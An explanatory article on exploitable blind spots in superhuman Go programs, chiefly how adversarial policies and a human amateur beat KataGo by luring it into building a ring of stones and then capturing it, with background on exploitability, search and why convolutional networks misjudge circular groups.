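# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman Go and real-time strategy agents

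## What does it mean for a very strong game-playing program to have a blind spot?

A blind spot is a kind of position or strategy that leads a strong game-playing program to make blunders that much weaker players would avoid. Researchers and human players have found blind spots in programs that beat the best humans at the board game Go, and in agents that reached professional level or above at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Opponents who exploited these blind spots generally played worse than the programs they beat, but won by finding a specific weakness and steering the game towards it.

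In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, when experts had thought such play was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Go programs have grown stronger since, and people routinely call them superhuman, meaning that they can beat the best human players in ordinary play. A program that meets this standard may still lose badly to other opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though the opponent itself lost to human amateurs.

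### Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other.

Capture depends on liberties, the empty points next to a stone along the lines (diagonals do not count). A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three on the side and two in the corner. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a string's last liberty, the whole string comes off the board. Large strings can be captured in the same way, and losing one usually decides the game.

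Much of the fighting in Go is about whether a group of stones can be captured. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains this to beginners using the idea of an eye, an empty space that a group encloses. A player may not put a stone where it would have no liberties, unless that move captures something. If a black group encloses a single empty point, White can fill all the outside liberties, then play on the inner point and capture the group. If the group encloses two separate points, it is alive, because White would have to fill both at once and either move alone is illegal. A group that cannot make two eyes and is cut off by living enemy stones is dead, even while its stones remain on the board. When two neighbouring groups both lack eyes, the fight often becomes a race to fill the other side's liberties first, and a player who miscounts can lose a group that looked safe.

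The game ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs normally play under rules that score the board automatically, without this agreement. Each side gets a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White also gets about seven points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first.

Go has an unusually good handicap system. The weaker player takes Black and starts with up to nine stones on the board. Players' grades are measured in stones, so the difference in grade between two amateurs is the number of stones that should make their game even.

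### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Unlike Go, StarCraft II, a war game from Blizzard Entertainment, has no turns and hides part of the game from each player. Each player commands one of three races with quite different units, gathers resources, builds an army and directs it on several fronts at once. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a fog of war that covers every area the player has not scouted, so a player has to send units to find out what the enemy is building, and guess the rest. A typical game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat professional players in 2019 and reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the game's public ladder, but nobody has shown that it surpasses the best humans.

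In Dota 2, two teams of five try to break into each other's bases. Each player controls one character with its own spells and abilities. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) puts the average game at 40 minutes, so the benefit of a decision may come only much later. Here too, each team sees only part of the game, and both sides act at the same time. OpenAI's system for the game, OpenAI Five, ran one network for each of the five characters. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system defeated the reigning world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public.

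### How a Go program chooses a move

Modern Go programs mostly follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. Its core is a neural network that takes the board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, high for moves that look promising, and an estimate of who will win. The first AlphaGo used two separate networks for these jobs, a policy network and a value network. People still use those names, although in later programs the policy and value are two outputs, or "heads", of a single network.

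The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It searches. Starting from the current position it walks down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that it has not examined before, asks the value network for an estimate, and adds the position to the tree. Then it starts again from the top. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule for choosing a branch: at each step, take the move c with the highest score, where

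score(c) = Q(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Q(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after c, P(c) is the policy network's probability for c, N(c) is the number of earlier walks through c, and N is the sum of these counts over all the candidate moves. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has explored little.

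Which moves the search tries depends heavily on the policy network. After 1,000 walks, an untried move with a policy probability of 30% has a bonus of about 10, while one with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of about 0.03. KataGo also initially assumes that an untried move is slightly worse than the moves already explored, by up to 0.2 on the same scale. With Wu's settings, the search can therefore make roughly 33,000 walks before it tries the 0.1% move, provided that the other moves keep looking good. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it is slow to correct one that it can find only by trying a move with a tiny probability. It also still depends on the value estimate at the end of every unfinished line.

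A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before a move, and is the usual measure of how much it searches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, examined about 16,000 Go positions a second according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), or nearly a million in a minute. Very strong play requires far fewer. Wang and colleagues estimate that with no search, the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional, that with 8 visits a move it ranks within the world's top 500, and that at around 128 visits it surpasses every human.

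The network learns by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. KataGo started with random moves and used no human games. In each game, both sides use search to choose their moves. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the value head to predict who won. Search usually finds better moves than the raw network does, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate, and as the network improves, so does the search that uses it. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum, because the opponent starts as a beginner and improves along with the program. KataGo's first main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

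Wu added some variety to this process by taking a quarter of the policy's weight at the top of the search tree from random noise during training, so that unexpected moves are occasionally tried. But the opponent is always some version of KataGo. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it, and the search uses KataGo's own network to model the opponent's replies. Training therefore hardly covers opponents who play very differently, and theories of why self-play leaves gaps start from this limitation.

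### Average case and worst case

Ratings, tournament scores and win rates against the public all measure average-case strength, which is how well a player does over some range of opponents. Worst-case strength is how well the player does against the opponent most damaging to it, and it can be far lower than average-case strength.

Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents equally often, winning 99% of its games against 999 of them and 3% against the last one. Its overall win rate is (999 × 0.99 + 0.03) / 1,000, or 98.9%. In the Elo system, which converts expected scores into rating points, a 99% score against equally rated opponents corresponds to a lead of about 798 points, and 98.9% to about 782. That 16-point difference is too small to make anyone suspect that one opponent beats the program in 97% of their games.

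The 98.9% figure applies when opponents turn up more or less at random, and the 3% figure applies when someone who wants the program to lose chooses the opponent.

### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for the worst case. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set them out for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ. The best response to π is the σ that makes this payoff as small as possible. A perfect player picks the π whose worst case is least bad, and the payoff that this guarantees is the minimax value of the game, V:

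V = max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

The exploitability of a strategy is the distance by which its own worst case falls short of V:

exploitability(π) = V − min over σ of u(π, σ)

When a game's two sides differ, as Black and White do in Go, Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over both. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent, however well informed, can do better against the player than against perfect play.

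Exploitability can be worked out by hand in rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone, so V is 0. Suppose another player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses 40% of the rounds, ties 30% and wins 30%, for an average of −0.1. Constant rock only breaks even against this player, and constant scissors loses 0.1 a round. Constant paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. But constant paper is a poor strategy in general. It loses every round to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player it beats.

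Nobody can do this calculation for Go, because finding an exact best response means going through the whole game tree. That is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Go has something like 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers instead train an attacker. Its strategy, called an adversarial policy, is trained only to beat one particular opponent, the victim, using legal moves. The best response does at least as well against the victim as any trained attacker, so an attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. With alternating colours, V is 0 in Go by symmetry. A program that wins 3% of its games against some attacker averages 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94, so its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

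A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the attacker may have missed a weakness. Timbers and colleagues tested their attack method on poker variants whose true exploitability they could compute. The learned attack recovered 93% of the true figure against an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning in Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, but only 69% in a much larger poker game against a crude strategy that always calls.

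The Leduc agent also shows that ordinary matches may reveal little about how exploitable an agent is. CFR+, an algorithm that converges on perfect play, won 0.72 chips a game from it, while the attacker trained specifically against it won about 2.2, averaged over the two seats. By the exact calculation, the Leduc agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who moves at random.

In games like Go and chess, which have no luck or hidden information, a perfect opponent can win every game by exploiting a single error, as long as it can reliably steer towards that error and the error turns a win into a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line therefore has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues report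 how much training their attackers needed alongside the win rates. KataGo's play is expected to be imperfect, since Go is too large for anyone to have mastered completely. A blind spot is more surprising because it involves errors that a much weaker player would not make.

Games with hidden information pose a different difficulty, because a good player often has to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that AlphaZero-style search, though successful in games like Go, cannot minimise exploitability in poker.

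### Non-transitivity

Someone who beats KataGo might just be better at Go. To distinguish this from exploitation, researchers look for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a game of skill, most people expect whoever beats the champion to also beat everyone the champion beats.

Wang and colleagues' adversarial policy beats KataGo. A stronger all-round Go player would do that too, but they say they would have hesitated to call such a result an attack, however useful it might be. They looked for a third player who loses to KataGo and beats the adversarial policy, and found that human amateurs do both. General skill at Go cannot explain all three results, because a program stronger than KataGo all round would also beat the amateurs, so the policy's wins must come from something particular to KataGo.

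Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. Each player gets one number, and the predicted result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' numbers, so A cannot be rated above B, B above C and C above A. Li and colleagues used ranking methods that allow for cycles when they compared game-playing algorithms in 2026. Wang and colleagues used Elo to estimate KataGo's strength at different numbers of visits. Their estimates rely on a chain of matches between programs that ends with a few professionals, and they acknowledge that the chain assumes transitivity.

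## How can an amateur beat the strongest Go program?

An amateur can beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring before KataGo defends it. Nobody seems to have won games this way before 2022, although KataGo had been public for three years and many professionals had played against it or used it for analysis. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to find ways of beating KataGo, and Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned this method by studying the network's games.

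### How the attacker trained

The attacker, or adversary, can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it also has gray-box access to KataGo: it can give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but it cannot see the network's weights. The network stays fixed, so KataGo does not learn from its losses. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has this much access. Someone who plays the program on a server has less, so Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on programs that the adversary had not trained against.

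KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method called victim-play. The adversary trained only on its own turns because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary's search also had to be different. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, which suits self-play. Adversarial tree search uses two networks. On the adversary's turns, it chooses a branch by nearly the same rule as KataGo, and on KataGo's turns, it uses KataGo's network. The simpler version, the sampling variant, picks KataGo's reply at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy head. It leaves positions where it is KataGo's turn out of its averages unless the game has ended there, so the value of a line depends on the adversary's network and on finished games.

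Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that wins unless KataGo finds one saving move, and KataGo's policy head gives that move a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would concentrate on the saving move, as the opponent's best reply, and reject the trap. The sampling search tries that move only about one time in fifty, so it rates the trap highly. That rating is right if KataGo plays without search. If KataGo does search, it may find the saving move, and the adversary will have underestimated KataGo.

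The recursive variant fixes this by running a full KataGo search at every point in the tree where KataGo is to move, which takes far more computation. An adversary that examines 600 positions per move, playing against a KataGo that examines 4,096, would need about 2.5 million evaluations for each stone it plays. The team therefore trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly for tests.

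The adversary started with random weights, partly because gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's, and partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns little about how to win. The adversary therefore trained on a curriculum that began with old, weak versions of KataGo, whose developers publish networks from throughout its training. Once it won more than half its games against one version, it moved on to the next. In later stages, it played the newest network with increasing amounts of search, and had to win 75% of its games before moving on. The adversary's own network is small, and needs roughly a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's does to evaluate a position.

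### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's network.

The adversary won after taking just one corner. It let KataGo have nearly all the rest of the board, apart from a few stones scattered inside KataGo's area. KataGo could have captured these stones, but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

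The attack also depended on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Before scoring, the computer removes stray stones only if an algorithm can prove that they lie inside completely secure territory. It could not prove this for the adversary's stray stones, so most of KataGo's area counted for neither player, while the adversary's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time, and on average it predicted a lead of about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

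Many Go players were unimpressed, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, removed them, and given KataGo the win. One player later recalled in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that the first version of the study had been harshly criticized, and thought most of the criticism was deserved. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any other single set, and that they had switched off the optional features that make it pass early, as a human would. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that a few percent of its training games used these rules, or as much as 10% to 20% counting games with slightly different rules on matters such as self-capture.

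This is a reasonable defence of the test conditions, but the passing attack is still a weak result because it depends on KataGo playing with almost no search. When KataGo examined 8 positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive one. At 32 positions, the attack stopped working.

The passing attack was also easy to block. The team added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move outside its own secure territory, and the passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, with neither using search. But the patch created a small weakness. In positions called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patch forbids. Another of the team's adversaries learned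 to set up such positions, though it lost to unpatched KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo, with a longer curriculum of 28 stages that began with an early, small network and ended with the strongest one at 131,072 visits per move. For a while the run looked like a failure. In the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalls that they considered cancelling it but let it continue because they had some idle processors. The win rate jumped a few days later.

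Pelrine examined games from different points in the adversary's training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary could beat KataGo playing without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties. The adversary left many single stones of its own around that group, any of which KataGo could have captured on its next move. KataGo could usually save the group until the last move, and a modest amount of search was enough to detect the danger. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It didn't consistently beat KataGo playing with a lot of search until near 500 million steps. By then, KataGo's fatal mistake typically came several moves before the capture.

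Such a ring is a cyclic group, a set of connected stones that forms a loop around other stones. These groups are rare in normal play. Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, walks through a typical game in *Game analysis* from FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the team worked. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits a move, and the adversary plays White.

White plays poorly from the start. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have a large advantage. At move 20 White starts a small, square group in one quarter of the board. This group is dead by normal standards, and Black surrounds it. White's other moves are mostly close to the edges, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo often ignores moves in an area where it is already strong.

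At move 74 White begins to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, White surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which have by now joined into a ring. White has stones inside and outside the ring and needs only to fill the ring's remaining liberties. Black can still save the ring with one simple move, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, White plays move 189, and after that the ring cannot escape. The game lasts another 109 moves and White wins by 83.5 points.

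Wang and colleagues found that, for most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. FAR AI describes a game at 4,096 visits in which KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250, over 99% at move 254, under 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and under 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The adversary's own estimates in these games changed much more slowly and were less confident.

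The adversary seems to win because of the ring. It trained on boards of several sizes but beats KataGo only on boards that are 12×12 or larger, which are also the ones on which it builds the ring. The team also wrote a few cruder strategies by hand, such as playing at random around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search, but none of the handwritten strategies did well once KataGo had 4 visits.

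### Does more search help?

The cyclic adversary was trained against the patched KataGo, but it also beats the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues got these results against the unpatched program, with the adversary at 600 visits throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

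The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. KataGo needs only about 128 visits to surpass the best humans. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, and is about a hundred times what the Go program ELF OpenGo used in its matches against professionals.

The last two rows are less precise than the others. With 50 games each, the drop from 82% to 72% could easily be chance. To finish the longest games sooner, the team also split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make it a little weaker for the same number of visits. The adversary also played below its best. It lost 9 of the 50 games at a million visits, and in 5 of those it had a winning position but let the ring escape because its sampling search failed to predict KataGo's defense. The recursive search found the right move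 in all five positions, in some of them by simulating only 10 of KataGo's visits. More ordinary search did not help the adversary, which did best with 128 to 600 visits.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

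However, the adversary also adapts to search. In its wins against KataGo with little search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The longer delay means KataGo has to look further ahead to find the capture, along lines that its value network wrongly rates as good. The team took five of these last-chance positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

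Training the cyclic adversary that found this attack took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but KataGo searched heavily in many of them, which accounts for most of the compute. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Discovering the weakness therefore took serious resources, though far fewer than building KataGo, and exploiting it once it was known took almost none.

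### The adversary loses to beginners

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, played both adversaries and won every game. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points with each colour.

The team also ran the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and finished with a grade of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Amateur grades go from around 30 kyu, for a complete beginner, down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan.

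The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adversary, because in these games its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its human opponent's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary often does badly even against other versions of KataGo. Bad luck is also hard to accept as an explanation for its grade, which is based on 2,300 games.

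### Winning by hand

When one neural network beats another, its winning moves might be too exact or obscure for a person to use. Pelrine tested this by studying the adversary's games and then playing its strategy without computer help.

Wang and colleagues describe the plan the amateur followed. The player first makes a small group and gets the program to surround it, which creates a ring of the program's stones. The player then surrounds the ring from outside and makes its capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, the player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

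Pelrine's best-known result is 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot on KGS that runs a customised version of KataGo and has no connection with the researchers. It was the strongest bot available on the server at the time, ranked 9 dan. Press reports were a little imprecise about the opponent. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, which follows a story in the Financial Times, gives the correct score but names the loser as KataGo. In the one game that Pelrine lost, according to FAR AI, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

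Wang and colleagues report that an amateur won more than 90% of fifteen games against the program. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. Even 68% would be extraordinary for an amateur against a program of this strength.

Pelrine then gave the same bot a head start of 3, 5 and finally 9 handicap stones, and won each time. With a nine-stone handicap, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The handicap also makes the attack harder to set up, since the bot's stones surround the inside group from the beginning. By move 141 Pelrine had closed the outer circle, but it had many gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its ring or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, lost the ring, and resigned at move 227.

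To rule out a badly configured KGS bot as the explanation, Pelrine also beat KataGo itself when it was running at 100,000 visits a move with a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament. The team reports the win but no match score, so the method can work at that level, but it is unclear how often.

Pelrine is a very strong amateur, so we can't tell from his 14 wins alone how much skill the attack needs. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", and that an intermediate player could use it. There is some evidence for this in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek in February 2023, where one contributor notes that a player of only 5 kyu had reported a successful attempt two months earlier.

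The discussion in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* shows people working out the attack from the published games. One player made a KataGo bot lose a large group but neglected the rest of the board and lost the game. Another posted a win against a KataGo bot that examined 50 positions per move. The team estimates that a bot at this setting plays somewhere between the level of a top-500 professional and a superhuman level. The game used Japanese rules, which are commonly used by human players, so the complaint about computer scoring made against the first attack does not apply.

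### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues next ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other programs they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a 17 kyu player would normally win no games against such programs, and even top professionals almost never win. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

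An experienced Go player who commented under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought the adversary won so rarely against other programs because it had memorised KataGo's habits, not because those programs understand rings better. In this player's view, all the current neural-network programs misjudge the same final positions just as badly. But the adversary leaves ways out that KataGo happens not to take, and a different program may take one by chance without ever detecting the danger. Human attackers, by contrast, usually close off every way out once they have a winning position.

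If this is right, humans should do better than the adversary against unfamiliar programs, and the results so far are consistent with that. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and, according to FAR AI, won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096 visits. That 67% win rate is much higher than the adversary's 6%, though the sample is small and Leela Zero had less search than in the machine test. Other people have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, and FineArt, a leading Chinese program.

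At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to attack a copy of AlphaZero. They won 90% of their games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They may have found a different weakness. In the same discussion, one of Wang's co-authors said that a final position in an early version of the Timbers paper did not look like the result of capturing a ring, and another commenter pointed out that this version mentioned a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passing.

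The finished adversary easily beats a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but does much worse against the very early network its curriculum began with. Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on games from about 220 million steps into the adversary's training, when it was still attacking large groups that were mostly not rings. The early network probably failed to recognize those traps too, but it plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the large group.

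Wu had known for some time that KataGo misjudged rings. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, posting as lightvector, he writes that the problem was first discovered in about 2020 or 2021, and that he then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo. All of them made the same mistakes. Wang's team learned of this only after they had trained their adversary, and until then nobody knew that a player could deliberately create such positions in game after game.

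## Why does the program misjudge circular groups?

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed the leading explanation. He thinks the network learned a way of counting a group's liberties that works for almost every shape but counts the same liberties repeatedly when the group forms a ring, so a ring that is about to be captured looks safe.

### Counting round a ring

The KataGo networks that lost to the cyclic attack are convolutional. Each layer computes new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers for that point and the eight points around it. Information travels only one space per layer, so it needs many layers to get from one end of a long group to the other. Wu compares this to a game of telephone in the comments under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong.

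He suggests that some of the network's channels learn to pass liberty counts along connected stones. In a straight row of stones, the network would add each stone's own liberties to the count arriving from the left and pass the sum to the right. It would do the same in the other direction. Adding the counts from both sides to a stone's own liberties gives the total for the whole row. The method also works for groups with branches, as long as the branches don't form a loop.

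Suppose a square ring of 16 black stones, five to a side, has only three liberties left, each next to a different stone. After 16 steps, the clockwise count at each stone has gone all the way round the ring, so it includes all three liberties. The anticlockwise count does too, which brings the stone's total to at least six. The counts keep going round because a ring, unlike a row, has no ends where they would stop, and after 32 steps the total is at least twelve. This matters because a group with three liberties may need help at once, while a player can usually leave a group with twelve alone.

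Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, describes the same idea as a walk along the group in every direction, counting eyes or liberties until the group ends. If the walk passes a ring's only eye twice, the ring seems to have the two eyes that would make it alive.

A correct method has to keep track of what it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores connected points without recording where it has been. That code is shorter and works on branching shapes, but it fails on loops.

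Training could still teach the network the harder method if the easy one led to enough losses. Wu estimates that less than 0.1% of normal games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and commentators treat it as news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, but they cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

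Even when a large ring occurs, the wrong method often gives the right answer. Go players distinguish real eyes from false ones, which the opponent can destroy by capturing some of the surrounding stones because those stones are not all connected. In a ring, the stones may be connected the long way round, which makes false eyes real. Players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon. A network that overestimates the safety of rings will therefore judge some of them correctly by luck, which further weakens the pressure to learn the correct method.

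Two-headed dragons often caused errors in the tests Wu ran on other programs before the attack. Go networks also read ladders badly. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result can depend on a single stone on the far side.

### Breaking the ring

The LessWrong poster doubted that Wu's theory fully explained the problem, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving groups with inside liberties. Wu replied that this was evidence for the theory, since KataGo handles inside liberties well when there is no large ring but consistently fails when there is one. He had also edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, and the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside.

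Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test, using pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. They chose the changes to keep everything important to a Go player almost the same, including which groups were alive and what the best move was. They constructed one pair by hand and took another from a game that one of the researchers had played against KataGo. In both pairs, the ring was already doomed, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

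The team then looked for the source of the difference inside the network. At each layer, the network holds 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. At layer 26 of about 40, breaking the ring changed two or three channels across the entire board. The same channels stood out in both pairs and, more faintly, in a third pair where the ring was safe. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was broken in both positions and the researchers swapped an irrelevant stone.

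Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared, on the same board, KataGo networks from before and after December 2022, when its developers began adding ring positions to its training. The networks hardly differed up to about layer 11, and the difference became large around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, the channels that differed most were the ones that had responded to the broken ring. No earlier layer showed a comparable change across whole channels, except for a few early layers where the overall differences were small.

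This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself and that the error develops fairly late in its calculation, but it does not confirm that the network is counting liberties twice. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, since the networks had already begun to diverge several layers earlier. These channels also change across the whole board. A faulty liberty count should show up mainly along the ring, so this looks more like a later effect, perhaps on the estimate of who is winning.

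Nobody seems to have extracted the counting method from KataGo's weights. Wu was over 70% confident that convolution combined with too few examples was the main cause of the problem, even if his account was wrong in the details.

### Why search only partly helps

If a line in KataGo's search stops before the opponent captures the ring, the same network evaluates the final position and still rates the ring as safe. The search can detect the danger only if it follows the line to the capture, or close to it.

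Few of the lines KataGo searches reach the capture of a circular group. Suppose that, after KataGo's last chance to save the group, the attacker needs four more moves to capture it. The search mostly explores attacker moves elsewhere, because KataGo rates attacking a group with plenty of liberties as pointless. If each of the four attacking moves gets a tenth of the visits that reach the position before it, only one visit in 10,000 reaches the capture. A search of 4,096 visits will probably miss it, while one of 10 million will reach it about a thousand times. If each move instead gets a hundredth of the visits, the fraction falls to one in 100 million.

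These numbers are only illustrative, and the shares don't stay fixed. Once a few visits have found the capture, the attacking moves start to look good and the search explores them more. This could explain why KataGo's estimate of its chances often collapses suddenly or swings back and forth.

The need to delay the capture could also explain why the adversary took so long to learn to beat KataGo when it searched heavily. Wang and colleagues think that the adversary's early ring captures came too soon after KataGo's last chance to escape, and that a successful attack needed a gap of at least three moves.

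### Would a different kind of network do better?

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack in 2023 seem to have used convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. The main alternative is the transformer, the design behind large language models. Its attention mechanism lets each point on the board use information from any other point within a single layer, so the information doesn't have to pass from stone to stone. Wu wrote in 2023 that he had no idea whether this would help, and that nobody he knew had tried it in Go.

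In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program through self-play much as KataGo's developers do, but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. Training took 563 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. The program was weaker than a convolutional one with the same computation per move, but the researchers estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits.

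*Vision transformer*, the team's page of annotated games, also describes three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after misplaying a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger. It won the rematch, for which Li agreed to avoid that pattern.

The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained the original adversary further against it, and the adapted version won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting. He built a loose square group for it to surround and kept plenty of liberties for his own outer stones, and by move 208 the ring could no longer be saved.

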